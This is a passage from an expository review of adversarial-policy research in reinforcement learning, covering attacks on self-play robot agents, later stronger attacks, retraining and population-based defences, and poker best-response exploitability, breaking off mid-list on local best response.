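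An independent group repeated the experiment and got a similar pattern of results. In the Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the adversary won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend. Against the three Sumo Humans opponents it won 70%, 12% and 36%, a wider spread than in the original experiment. It failed against all four Ants.

### Hiding the adversary from the victim

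A blocker on the ground might still win by getting in the way. To test for this, Gleave and colleagues made a masked version of each victim. They left its network unchanged but replaced the numbers describing the opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The masked victim couldn't see what the adversary was doing, but it could still sense and control its own body, and the adversary could still trip it or block its path.

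| Share of games the blocker won | Normal runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner to its opponent's position made it worse against a normal blocker, because it could no longer dodge, but raised its win rate against the adversary from 14% to 99%. This is the paper's best evidence for why the attack works. The two runners differed only in whether the network received the adversary's position, so the adversary must have won by influencing what the runner saw. The result also shows that the runner was physically able to reach the line in almost every game.

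Gleave and colleagues found the same trend in their other games, though it was weaker. The Safe RL Team reproduced it only in You Shall Not Pass, where its masked runner won 99.2% of games against the adversary. The group attributed the difference to a detail of the masking. In the other games, a player observes some positions relative to its own body. If masking holds those values fixed, the opponent appears to move with the player, which is itself unusual. According to the group, the original experiment had instead updated the relative position as the victim moved. Masking is therefore a clean test only in You Shall Not Pass, where the two teams' results agree.

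A perfectly rational agent would not show this result, because it can ignore information that does not help and so never does worse on average for having more. The runner could not ignore the opponent's position. Its network had learned to use that information during self-play, when doing so helped, and kept using it even when that made the runner fall. Gleave and colleagues saw a trade-off for designers, because extra observations improve performance in ordinary conditions but give an adversary more to manipulate.

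### A cycle of winners

The results form a loop when the masked runner is included. The adversary beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compared this to rock-paper-scissors and called it surprising, because the real sports the games imitate are close to transitive.

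The evidence for one step in the loop is weak. The normal runner won only 52% or 53% of its games against the normal blocker, and over 1,000 games such a small lead could be due to chance. But the case against transitivity doesn't depend on that step. In a transitive game, the better of two runners would do better against every blocker. Here the normal runner does better against one blocker and the masked runner does better against the other, by margins far too large to be luck, so no single ranking of the runners can be right.

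Mixing the options protects a player better than using either one alone, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a runner chose at random before each game whether to look at its opponent, and looked in two thirds of games. The figures in the table imply that it would lose about 57% of games to either blocker. That is worse than the 47% the normal runner loses to its usual opponent, but far better than the 86% it loses to the adversary.

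Gleave and colleagues concluded that developers should be wary of self-play and other methods that assume transitivity. In the interview with Filan, Gleave added that transitivity depends on the policies considered as well as the rules of the game. He imagined adding a flaw to an almost perfect player, so that it resigns whenever it recognises a particular weak opponent. That opponent then beats a player who beats everyone else. Any game can be made non-transitive in this way. A professional goalkeeper presumably has few flaws that an amateur could trigger by lying down, but a trained network may contain such flaws by accident.

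Gleave also described an experiment that helps explain why self-play had missed the flaw. The team used the attack method to continue training normal opponents, which already won many of their games, against the fixed victim, but these opponents did not improve. Adversaries that started from random policies found a much better response in You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend. The normal opponents had evidently reached a local equilibrium, and a standing blocker would have to pass through many worse policies before it learned to win by lying down.

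### The number of coordinates under the adversary's control

Researchers had argued that image classifiers become easier to fool as the number of input values grows. Gleave and colleagues similarly proposed that a victim policy is more vulnerable the more of its observations the adversary controls. In the two sumo games they compared, the opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers for a Humanoid but only 15 for an Ant, and the adversaries won much less often in Sumo Ants, as the hypothesis predicts.

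Even if every coordinate had only two possible settings, 15 coordinates would allow about 33,000 poses and 24 would allow nearly 17 million, so self-play would leave a larger share of the Humanoid's poses untried.

However, the two bodies differ in more than the number of coordinates. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that an Ant is stable, with four legs and a low centre of mass. It stays up if it applies a constant force to its joints. A Humanoid has to balance all the time, so a small error by its network can make it fall. The Ant victims might make just as many errors without falling. Filan suggested having an adversarial Ant wrestle a Humanoid victim, which would separate the two explanations. Gleave liked the idea, but the team had attacked only OpenAI's published players, and OpenAI had not trained any for such a match.

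The victims' training may also have mattered. Bansal and colleagues suspected that an Ant with a random policy is still a decent opponent in a small arena, while a Humanoid with a random policy falls within a few steps. Players trained against older versions of their opponents, so the Ants probably had much more practice against opponents that behaved strangely but didn't fall quickly, which alone could have made them harder to confuse.

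Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an adversary needs many coordinates. In their small simulated world, a robot has to load two boxes onto a cart while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road. Neither may cross the road, so the human cannot interfere and its position is irrelevant to the task. The robot observes the whole state exactly. It earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, for a maximum of 6, and loses 0.005 points at every timestep. A game ends after 500 timesteps if the robot has not finished.

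The researchers trained five robots for 800,000 timesteps each alongside a human who moved at random. For each robot, they then trained three adversarial humans, also for 800,000 timesteps, to minimize that robot's score. All the robots scored close to the maximum with the random human. Every robot did much worse against at least one of its own adversaries, and in the worst case the average score fell by 126%, to below zero. Typically, the adversary lingered near a corner of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out.

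Some adversaries also worked on robots they had not been trained to beat. One reduced the average score of such a robot by 6.05 points, and did more damage to another than the adversaries trained against that robot did. An attacker might therefore be able to train on a substitute without any access to the real victim.

These adversaries controlled little more than two numbers, the human's coordinates on the map, so an attack does not require a large number of dimensions. Lim and Soh did not vary that number, so more dimensions could still make attacks easier. Their robots were also easier targets in some ways, because they had not learned through self-play, no opponent had ever tried to hinder them, and each adversary trained for as long as its victim had.

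Lim and Soh then changed how the human moved during the robots' training. The original random human chose a new direction at every step, so it rarely got far from where it started. The new one walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, which took it over much more of the map. Robots trained with it averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 points against all fifteen adversaries, so the attack had almost no effect. Their networks still gave weight to the human's position, but the robots now apparently responded to it correctly. Lim and Soh do not state whether they trained new adversaries against these robots. If they reused the old ones, new adversaries might have done better.

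This suggests a more precise version of the dimensionality claim, that more dimensions matter because they leave more gaps in the victim's experience. On this account, the vulnerable robots had seen too few of the positions the human could take. A wandering human can cover a flat map in a reasonable time, but no training run could cover every pose of a body with 24 joint coordinates. Lim and Soh caution that thorough coverage may be infeasible in more complex settings.

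### Unfamiliar inputs and the victim's activations

Gleave and colleagues used the random and motionless opponents to test whether any strange behaviour would defeat the victims, as it might if gaps in experience were the problem. Both opponents fall over and look much like the adversary, and the victims had presumably seen little of either after the earliest stage of training. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. The team concluded that most victims could cope with unfamiliar observations unless an attacker had optimised them.

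The evidence is weaker for Kick and Defend, where random and motionless goalies won 30% to 50% of games. Some of these wins would have come from kicks that missed an effectively undefended goal, but the adversary won far more often, at 93%. The tests also covered only two of the many possible kinds of odd opponent. They show that strangeness alone is not enough to defeat the runner, but the adversary may still have needed poses that the runner had never encountered.

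The team also examined what happened inside the victims' networks. At each timestep they recorded the activations, the outputs of the network's internal units, as a list $x$ of 128 numbers. They collected 20,000 timesteps of play against each opponent. Then they took the recordings from games against one normal opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model to them, which describes a cloud of points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters:

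$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Each of the 20 clusters has a weight $w_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which sets the cluster's width and orientation. A low value of $p(x)$ means the network's state would be unusual in games against that normal opponent.

The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent. In Kick and Defend, activations from other normal opponents were almost as likely as those from held-out recordings of the first normal opponent. But in Sumo Humans, they were as unlikely as those from the random opponent, perhaps because the wrestlers had learned different styles.

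For a visual comparison, the researchers used t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points on a flat map and keeps close neighbours together where possible. In Kick and Defend, the points for the adversary, the random opponent and the normal opponent formed clearly separate groups, with the adversary's the most widely scattered. The team tried eight settings and chose the one that gave the clearest picture. The scatter is weaker evidence than the separation, because t-SNE does not reliably preserve the size of groups.

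Neither analysis can show that the unusual activations made the victim lose. According to the paper, the random opponent's activations were only slightly more likely than the adversary's, although Gleave later described the gap to Filan as much larger. If the paper is right, a runner can enter a very unusual internal state and still win over 99% of its games against the random opponent. In Sumo Humans, the normal wrestlers caused activations as unlikely as the random opponent's but won far more often than it did. The outcome must depend on which unusual state the victim enters, and the likelihood score does not distinguish between these states.

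The victim's fall could also be causing the unusual activations. The network's input includes the position of the victim's own body, so a victim that has started to fall will have unusual activations whatever made it fall, and the recordings mix timesteps from before and after the fall begins. To test whether the activations caused the fall, the researchers would have had to replace particular activations with normal ones and see whether the victim stayed up. Masking makes a similar change to the network's input, so it supports a causal claim that the recorded activations cannot.

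Gleave told Filan his guess about the mechanism. In self-play, a kicker may learn to predict a goalie's dive from the way it leans, and step to the other side. An adversary could position its limbs so that this signal goes far beyond its usual range. The kicker's normally sensible step would then become so large that it loses its balance. This would explain why masking helps and why random movements seldom have the same effect. But Gleave stressed that nobody yet understood what was going on, and the team did not identify any such signal in a network.

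### The strength of the victims

Bansal and colleagues had already reported that after very long training, a player could become good against its own opponent without being good against opponents from other runs. They also observed win rates rising and falling as the two sides kept adapting to each other. As a remedy, they trained three policies together, each playing the others and past versions. The best of these clearly outperformed the best Humanoid wrestler from ordinary self-play, but the method made little difference for the Ants.

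So the adversaries might only have been exploiting known overfitting in these players. Gleave and colleagues replied that the victims could beat a range of opponents, but the game You Shall Not Pass cannot support that claim, because OpenAI had published only one pair of players for it. The only normal blocker was the one the runner had trained with.

The results from the other games are mixed. In sumo, the best normal opponent beat the median Humanoid wrestler in 71% of games, while the adversary beat it in 62%. Because sumo is symmetric, the first result implies that the wrestler's exploitability is at least 0.42, and the second implies only that it is at least 0.24. An ordinary player from another training run therefore revealed more of this wrestler's weakness than the adversary did.

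Other evidence suggests that the victims were competent. They handled random opponents well in two of the three Humanoid games, and one wrestler had withstood the wind. The masked runner's 99% shows that poor running did not cause the losses in You Shall Not Pass. Gleave told Filan in an interview that the team had deliberately used OpenAI's players so that nobody could attribute the result to mistakes in its own training, and that OpenAI had evaluated them thoroughly by the standards of the field. The paper calls the players state of the art, but Gleave conceded to Filan that they were "not about to win the World Cup" and that the team had not attacked a truly state-of-the-art agent such as AlphaGo.

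### Changed rules and a single set of games

Gleave and colleagues changed one rule of the sumo game. Originally, if a player fell before its opponent had touched it, the result was a tie. They counted such a fall as a loss, and acknowledged that this permits attacks without physical contact. The change presumably raised the adversary's win rate, but the victims' training had already penalized such falls. Bansal and colleagues had given both wrestlers −1,000 points for a tie, the same as for a loss.

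A similar difference in the rewards for You Shall Not Pass may matter more. Bansal and colleagues gave the blocker 1,000 points for stopping the runner if it was still standing at the end, and nothing if it had fallen. They also gave a successful goalie 500 extra points for touching the ball and 500 more for staying upright, because this made its play look more realistic. The adversaries were rewarded only for winning.

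Blockers and goalies in self-play therefore had an incentive to stay on their feet, and the runner and kickers would have had little practice against opponents that had learned to win from the ground. This lack of practice probably explains part of the adversaries' advantage over normal opponents, but it cannot explain all of it, because the normal opponents did not improve when the team trained them further with the attack method. The runner lost 1,000 points whenever it failed to reach the line, whether or not the blocker was standing.

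Filan questioned whether the attack differed from adding noise to the victim's input. The victim observes the adversary's joint positions directly, so the adversary sets part of that input by moving its limbs. Gleave answered that the adversary's choice is much more limited. Its limbs cannot pass through each other, its joints bend only so far, and it must avoid moves that lose the game, such as leaving the goal area. The attack was less successful in Sumo Humans, where the rules restrict the adversary most, than in the other two Humanoid games.

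The link between action and observation is nevertheless unusually simple in these games, and Gleave and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their work. They also used only one set of games and attacked only victims trained by self-play. The Safe RL Team's rerun used the same games and victims. Lim and Soh's robots came from a different environment and had not learned by self-play, but each adversary again controlled its victim's observations directly by moving its own body. Gleave's team proposed testing the attack further in driving simulators, chess and Go.

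## Stronger attacks and attempts at defence, 2019 to 2022

The 2019 experiment did not establish how much of the victims' weakness it had exposed, or whether more training could remove that weakness. Three new attacks in 2021 and 2022 won more games than the 2019 method in most direct comparisons. Retraining victims against particular adversaries protected them from those adversaries, but when researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained victims, the new adversaries could still beat them.

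### Provoking large reactions

The 2019 attack used ordinary PPO and rewarded the adversary only for winning, so the adversary had to come across the victim's mistakes by trial and error. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a term that steers the adversary towards them:

$$L_{ad} = \lVert \hat{a}_\nu^{(t+1)} - a_\nu^{(t+1)} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{o}_\nu^{(t+1)} - o_\nu^{(t+1)} \rVert_1$$

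$o_\nu$ and $a_\nu$ are what the victim observed and did at the next timestep of a recorded game. The hats mark what it would have observed and done if the adversary had followed its updated policy. The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation causes a large change in its action. The pixel attacks on Atari agents aimed for the same effect, but here the adversary can change what the victim observes only by moving.

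The full objective is $L_{PPO} + \lambda^{(t)} L_{ad}$, where the weight $\lambda^{(t)}$ is high at moments when the victim's action depends heavily on the adversary. The attacker cannot look inside the victim's network to find these moments, so it trains two networks of its own on recorded games. One predicts the victim's next observation, and the other, $F$, imitates the victim's policy. A standard method for explaining neural networks then computes how strongly each input number affects the output of $F$. With these importance scores in a list $g$, the weight is

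$$\lambda^{(t)} = \frac{1}{1 + I^{(t)}}, \qquad I^{(t)} = \lVert F(o_\nu^{(t)}) - F(o_\nu^{(t)} \odot g \odot M) \rVert_\infty$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for inputs that describe the adversary and 0 for all others, $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and the bars with $\infty$ give the largest difference. If $F$ outputs nearly the same action from the adversary's part of the observation as from the full observation, $I$ is close to 0 and the weight is close to 1.

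The attacker needs to know what the victim observes, which the 2019 attack did not require. Wu and colleagues consider this requirement realistic in games where both players see the same scene.

They tested the attack on the runner in You Shall Not Pass and on Roboschool Pong, a simulated table-tennis game. Averaged over eight training runs, their adversary won about 60% of games against the runner and 100% in Pong, while their rerun of the 2019 attack won 50% and 90%. Their adversary also reached a 50% win rate against the runner after about 11 million timesteps instead of 20 million.

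The gain depended on choosing the right moments. With a constant weight, the attack did no better against the runner than the 2019 method, and with random importance scores it won only about 40% of games. Giving the attacker the victim's real network instead of the imitation made almost no difference, so keeping the network secret did little to protect the victim.

However, the rerun of the 2019 attack won an average of 50% of its games, far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues had published. Wu and colleagues put this down to the random starting conditions of each run. The figures are also not directly comparable, because the 86% belongs to the best of five adversaries. The new attack was more reliable and faster to train, but its average of 60% does not show that the runner was weaker than the 2019 result had implied.

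### Lowering the victim's reward

A team with three of the same members changed the goal of the attack. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, pointed out that many games are not strictly zero-sum in the rewards they give to learning agents. A draw may cost both players points, and players may earn points during a game for things that do not harm the opponent. Their adversary therefore maximises the difference between the two players' expected rewards:

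$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \big( V_\alpha(s) - V_\nu(s) \big)$$

In a zero-sum game, $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$, so the difference is $2V_\alpha$ and the new goal is the same as the old one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no advantage in that case.

To train the adversary, they extended the PPO objective with a second part for the victim:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(l_t \hat{A}^\alpha_t,\ \text{clip}(l_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}^\alpha_t\big) - \min\big(l_t \hat{A}^\nu_t,\ \text{clip}(l_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}^\nu_t\big)\Big]$$

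The first part is the objective from 2019. In the second, $\hat{A}^\nu_t$ estimates how much better than expected the adversary's action turned out for the victim, so actions that help the victim become less likely. The attacker needs to know the victim's rewards but not its observations.

The new adversaries won more often than a rerun of the 2019 attack in all four robot games and in the strategy game StarCraft II. Over six pairs of runs, their win rate was higher by an average of 8 percentage points in Kick and Defend, 24 in You Shall Not Pass, 15 in Sumo Humans and 57 in StarCraft II. Their average win rate in StarCraft II peaked at 98%, compared with 31% for the older method.

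In Sumo Ants, the gain came from draws. A player gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for either a loss or a draw. An adversary that counts only its own points therefore gains nothing by turning a loss into a draw, but the difference between its points and the victim's rises from −2,000 to 0. The new adversary learned to jump to the ground before making contact with the victim, which counted as a draw, and it avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Hiding the adversary from the victim made no difference, so this adversary exploited a rule of the game rather than a mistake by the victim. Gleave and colleagues had ruled out the trick by counting such a fall as a loss.

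Problems with the StarCraft II comparison weaken it as evidence that the 2019 attack had understated the weakness of trained agents. Players earned intermediate rewards for killing enemies and collecting resources, so an adversary that maximised its own reward could do well without defeating anyone. A reviewer, whose comment remains in the published supplement, objected that this baseline was unsuitable because Gleave and colleagues had meant their adversaries to harm the victim, and suggested training an adversary only to minimise the victim's reward. Guo and colleagues tried this, and it failed completely in StarCraft II, apparently because an adversary has to build an economy and an army before it can interfere with an opponent on the other side of the map. But in the robot games, the 2019 attack had rewarded only the result of a match, so some of the gap may come from the rewards used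 for the StarCraft II baseline.

It is also doubtful that the StarCraft II adversary won by confusing its victim. When Guo and colleagues hid the adversary from the victim, the share of games that the victim won or drew rose only from 2% to 24%. Against the older method's adversary, the same change raised it from 64% to 98%. They suggest that their adversary may have been the stronger player. By contrast, hiding the adversary raised the victim's share to 98% in You Shall Not Pass and 94% in Kick and Defend.

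The StarCraft II victims were also far weaker than AlphaStar. The team had trained them itself on a small map, where they chose from 165 ready-made combinations of commands. The victims won more than 94% of games against the game's built-in, rule-based opponents.

An attacker can apparently practise on a much weaker agent than its target and still win. In another experiment, the team trained adversaries against mediocre victims, which won only 18% of games against the fully trained ones. These adversaries then beat the fully trained victims in 77% of games in You Shall Not Pass, 70% in Kick and Defend and 90% in StarCraft II.

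### Predicting the victim's next move

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, still trained the adversary to maximise the reward difference, but also gave it a prediction of the victim's next action. A second network, the imitator, predicts this action, $\tilde{a}_\nu$, and the adversary's policy becomes $\pi_\alpha(a_\alpha \mid s, \tilde{a}_\nu)$.

The imitator $\tilde{\pi}_\nu$ learns alongside the adversary, in competition with a discriminator $D$. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the real victim, and the imitator tries to make its own actions pass as real. In simplified form, the objective is

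$$\max_{\tilde{\pi}_\nu} \min_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}_\nu}\big[\log D(s, a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\nu}\big[\log(1 - D(s, a))\big] - V_\alpha(\tilde{\pi}_\nu)$$

The last term is the reward the adversary would expect against the imitator. Subtracting it makes the imitator a somewhat stronger player than the victim. Bui and colleagues added it because, early in training, the imitator has few recordings of the victim to learn from.

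They compared the three methods on the same robot victims, over 1,000 games each. The table shows the share of games each opponent won, followed by the share it tied where ties were common.

| Game | Normal opponent | 2019 attack | Guo and colleagues' attack | Attack with imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22%, tied 39% | 36%, tied 41% | 72%, tied 15% |
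| Sumo Ants | 39%, tied 17% | 10%, tied 31% | 2%, tied 79% | 3%, tied 77% |

Prediction made no difference in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner falls over without any contact. It helped most in Sumo Humans, where the adversary has to stay upright while the victim attacks. The adversary in that game learned to kneel on both knees and dodge.

The wrestling result is the best evidence that the first attack had understated a weakness. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the adversary's average score is again a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. The 2019 attack won 22% of games and lost 39%, for a score of −0.17, which is too low to show that the victim was exploitable. The attack by Guo and colleagues raised the bound to 0.13, and the attack with the imitator raised it to 0.59. The wrestler was the same in all three tests, so it was already at least this exploitable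 in 2019. Against the runner in You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, no later attack averaged more than the 86% win rate of the best adversary from 2019.

To test how much the forecast contributed, Bui and colleagues also removed the victim from the adversary's own observations. In Sumo Humans, the adversary with the imitator still won 66% of games, while the adversaries from the two older attacks won at most 1%. The forecast was clearly useful, but the imitator predicts from the full state of the game, so the forecast presumably gave the adversary some information about where the victim was, as well as what it would do next.

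### Retraining against a known adversary

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beats it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in 2019 with the runner from You Shall Not Pass, using the same training procedure as for the adversaries. They trained one version of the runner only against the adversary, and a second against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random before each game.

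Both versions learned to resist the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% (86% elsewhere in the paper) to about 10%. But the runner that had trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The runner with mixed training did better, but it still lost 57% of its games against the normal blocker, up from 48% before. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on signals that are useful against a normal opponent but easy for an adversary to manipulate.

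Wu and colleagues also found that retraining made victims worse against regular opponents. The retrained victims won more than 95% of games against the adversary in both You Shall Not Pass and Pong, but against regular opponents the runner won only 16% on average and the Pong player 41%. Wu and colleagues suspected that mixing adversarial and normal games in training would help, and the 2021 experiments by Guo and colleagues supported this. Retraining on equal numbers of each hardly changed the robots' results against regular opponents, and the StarCraft II agent improved from 46% to 83%.

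Guo and colleagues then varied the share of adversarial games from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A larger share generally made the victim more resistant to the adversary but worse against regular opponents. In both You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, 10% was enough to improve resistance. The best share differed from game to game, so a developer would have to find it by experiment. In Sumo Ants, no share helped, as one would expect if the adversary was exploiting the rule about draws.

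### Why a repaired victim needs a new attack

These results show that a victim can learn to beat an opponent it has practised against, but not that it has become less exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock and then retrains against paper will switch to scissors, which beats the old adversary every time but always loses to rock. Finding this new weakness requires an attacker that trains against the new policy.

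Gleave and colleagues did run such a test, training new adversaries against both retrained runners. These adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had won against the original runner, and they also beat the original runner. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it.

Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the retrained runners seemed harder to confuse. Tripping is closer to what a blocker is meant to do, and even a good runner might be vulnerable to it. But the retrained runners still lost most of their games, so retraining had changed how they lost without making them safe.

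The other three teams tested their retrained victims only against adversaries that already existed. Even so, testing against a different adversary from the one used in retraining could reveal that a defence had failed. In StarCraft II, the victim that Guo and colleagues retrained against the 2019 attack won or drew 87% of games against that attack's adversary, but only 4% against the adversary from their own attack. In Kick and Defend, the figures were 73% and 35%. Victims retrained against the newer attack did much better against the older one, winning or drawing 99% of games in StarCraft II and 66% in Kick and Defend.

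Bui and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested several retrained victims against their own adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner retrained against the 2019 attack won 46% of games, one retrained against the attack by Guo and colleagues won 58%, and one retrained against Bui and colleagues' adversary won 88%. Practising against a stronger adversary therefore seems to give broader protection. But all of these adversaries had trained against the original victims rather than the retrained ones, so the results, especially the 88%, are weak evidence of how a retrained victim would fare against a new attack.

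Hiding the opponent from the victim is no better as a defence, because a runner that can't see the blocker loses most of its games even to a normal one. In the Safe RL Team's experiment, masking reduced the runner's win rate against the normal blocker from 51% to 19%.

A mathematical proof of robustness could give stronger assurance than any failed attack, if its assumptions hold. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) later proposed a provable defence against adversarial policies in two-player games.

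### Training against a population

Gleave and colleagues had suggested a more ambitious defence, in which the victim would train against a large and changing group of opponents. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simple version of it. Ideally, the victim would learn a policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi_\nu} \max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha^{(t)}\right]$$

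which means that even the best possible adversary earns as little as possible. No training run can include every adversary. Self-play in effect uses a single opponent, and Czempin and Gleave used $n$ of them, in the hope that any new adversary would resemble one that the victim had already met.

The opponents shared a network design and a goal, and differed only in the random initialisation of their networks. Training alternated between two stages. First the opponents learned against a fixed copy of the main agent, and then the main agent learned against fixed copies of all the opponents. Each opponent trained for as many timesteps as the main agent, so with $n$ opponents the total was $n + 1$ times the main agent's training.

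According to Czempin and Gleave, Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) trained an agent against a group of adversaries that disturbed the physics of its environment, and found little benefit from enlarging the group beyond a fairly small size. Vinitsky's team tested its agents against adversaries from other training runs, whereas Czempin and Gleave trained new adversaries against each victim after its training was complete.

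Czempin and Gleave used two small games. One was laser tag, in which Lanctot and colleagues had earlier found that agents overfit to their partners. Czempin and Gleave made it zero-sum by taking a point from a player whenever the other scored. They trained five victims with each method for 25 million timesteps and attacked each victim with three new adversaries for 50 million. They measured robustness by the number of timesteps an adversary needed before it began to outscore its victim.

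Against self-play victims, this took fewer than 15 million timesteps on average, although some victims resisted the attack. The researchers then tested victims that had trained against 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the first success longer, but the results were noisy and each increase helped less than the one before. An adversary needed almost twice as many timesteps against a victim trained with 80 opponents as against a self-play victim.

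The defence took a lot of computation for what it achieved. Training with 80 opponents took 81 × 25 million, or about 2 billion, timesteps, while an attacker needed fewer than 30 million to start winning. Czempin and Gleave argue that this may still be acceptable, because a company that offers access to an agent over the internet can limit how often anyone plays against it, and many attackers have little computing power. They do not expect the defence to stop an attacker with the resources of a state.

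How long a victim withstands attack is also an imperfect measure of exploitability, which depends on how badly the victim can lose. A victim that loses after 30 million timesteps of attack may be just as exploitable as one that loses after 15 million. Adversaries that kept training eventually outscored the population-trained victims on average. Against the self-play victims, the adversaries' average results got worse after about 20 million timesteps, so these victims looked more robust by the end of the attack. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable adversary training. An attacker could avoid the decline by stopping early and keeping the best version.

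### A game that became vulnerable when the players could talk

The second game, Simple Push, takes place on a flat surface with two landmarks, one of which is the target. One player, the defender, knows which landmark is the target and tries to get close to it. The other, the aggressor, tries to stay close to the target and keep the defender away, but has to infer which landmark is the target from the defender's movements.

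The 2019 attack failed in the original version of the game. The researchers then added a channel that let each player send its opponent one of 50 symbols at every timestep. The symbols had no effect on movement or rewards, so an ideal player would ignore them. With the channel in place, the attack succeeded. After 25 million timesteps, an adversary controlling the defender earned almost twice as much reward as the victim's normal opponent. An adversary controlling the aggressor had only a small advantage, even after 50 million. Czempin and Gleave think the aggressor is the easier victim because it has to watch its opponent to find the target, which gives an adversary a chance to mislead it.

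Adding a channel to Simple Push tests the claim about dimensions better than comparing Humanoid and Ant wrestlers does, because the channel left the game's physics unchanged. The attack succeeded with channels of 50 or 100 symbols but not with 10. However, larger channels also made training slower and less stable, so the victims may have learned less well. Laser tag was vulnerable without an added channel, although it has far fewer dimensions than the robot games. More dimensions seem to make attacks easier, but a game with few dimensions is not necessarily safe.

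Population training worked much better in Simple Push than in laser tag. The researchers trained aggressors against 2, 4, 8 and 16 opponents and attacked them with 60 new adversaries in total. After 25 million timesteps of attack, these victims did about as well as the self-play victim against its normal opponent. The adversaries needed at least as much training as their victims to gain an advantage, and the advantage was still small after twice as much. Two opponents protected the victim as well as sixteen, and the total training required was only three times the main agent's own.

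Czempin and Gleave offer two explanations for the difference between the games. Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, so two opponents may be enough to cover them. Alternatively, slightly more varied training may have easily removed the weakness that the channel introduced. They suspect that the number of opponents a victim needs depends more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on the size of its state space. If so, population training might be practical in some visually complex games but require a great deal of compute in games with many strategies. Their experiments used only the 2019 attack, and they acknowledge that a stronger one might have beaten even the victims that resisted it.

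## Learning a best response, from poker to AlphaZero-style agents

Computer poker researchers were evaluating their programs by computing best responses to them years before anyone attacked the simulated robots. Most of these programs tried to approximate a Nash equilibrium, so their developers wanted to know how much each would lose to a perfect opponent. Timbers, Bard and colleagues later generalised this work into ISMCTS-BR, which learns an approximate best response with a neural network and tree search.

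### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. The two-player "limit" variant fixes the size of every bet, but the game still has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. The standard way to compute a best response visits all of them, which would take ten years at three billion states per second.

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the calculation time to just over a day on 72 processors. Their program works through the bets and public cards that a spectator would see. At each point, it lists how likely the fixed strategy is to have got there with each possible hand, then finds the best reply for all of its own hands at once. This avoids looking up the same probabilities up to 1,326 times, once for every pair of private cards.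 The researchers estimated that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as interchangeable made the game tree 21.5 times smaller.

Results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, and the small blind is half as much. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 mbb as the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/h. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

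Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The least exploitable, a version of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, would lose 135 mbb/h to a best response. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, would lose 300, although it had beaten Hyperborean by about 3 mbb/h when they played each other. PULPO, which won the event that rewarded the largest total winnings, would lose 399. The competition results had barely reflected these differences.

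The measurements also revealed a form of overfitting. Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly, so developers solved a smaller, abstract version that treated similar hands as identical and used the solution in the real game. As the solver ran longer, its strategy kept approaching an equilibrium of the abstract game, but its exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

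Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent who did not know the full strategy in advance was unlikely to win as much as their best responses did. They measured the worst case and did not study how hard it would be for an attacker to find the weaknesses by playing.

### Local best response

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips. It has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with 10¹⁴ in the limit game, so an exact calculation is out of the question. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a cheap substitute called local best response, or LBR. It needs to know how likely the victim is to take each action with each hand, and plays as follows:

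1. At the start of a hand, LBR considers every pair of cards that the victim could hold equally likely.
2. After each action by the victim, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the victim would take this action with those cards. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. On its own turn, it computes its probability $w$ of winning if nobody bets again, by going through all the public cards that could still appear.
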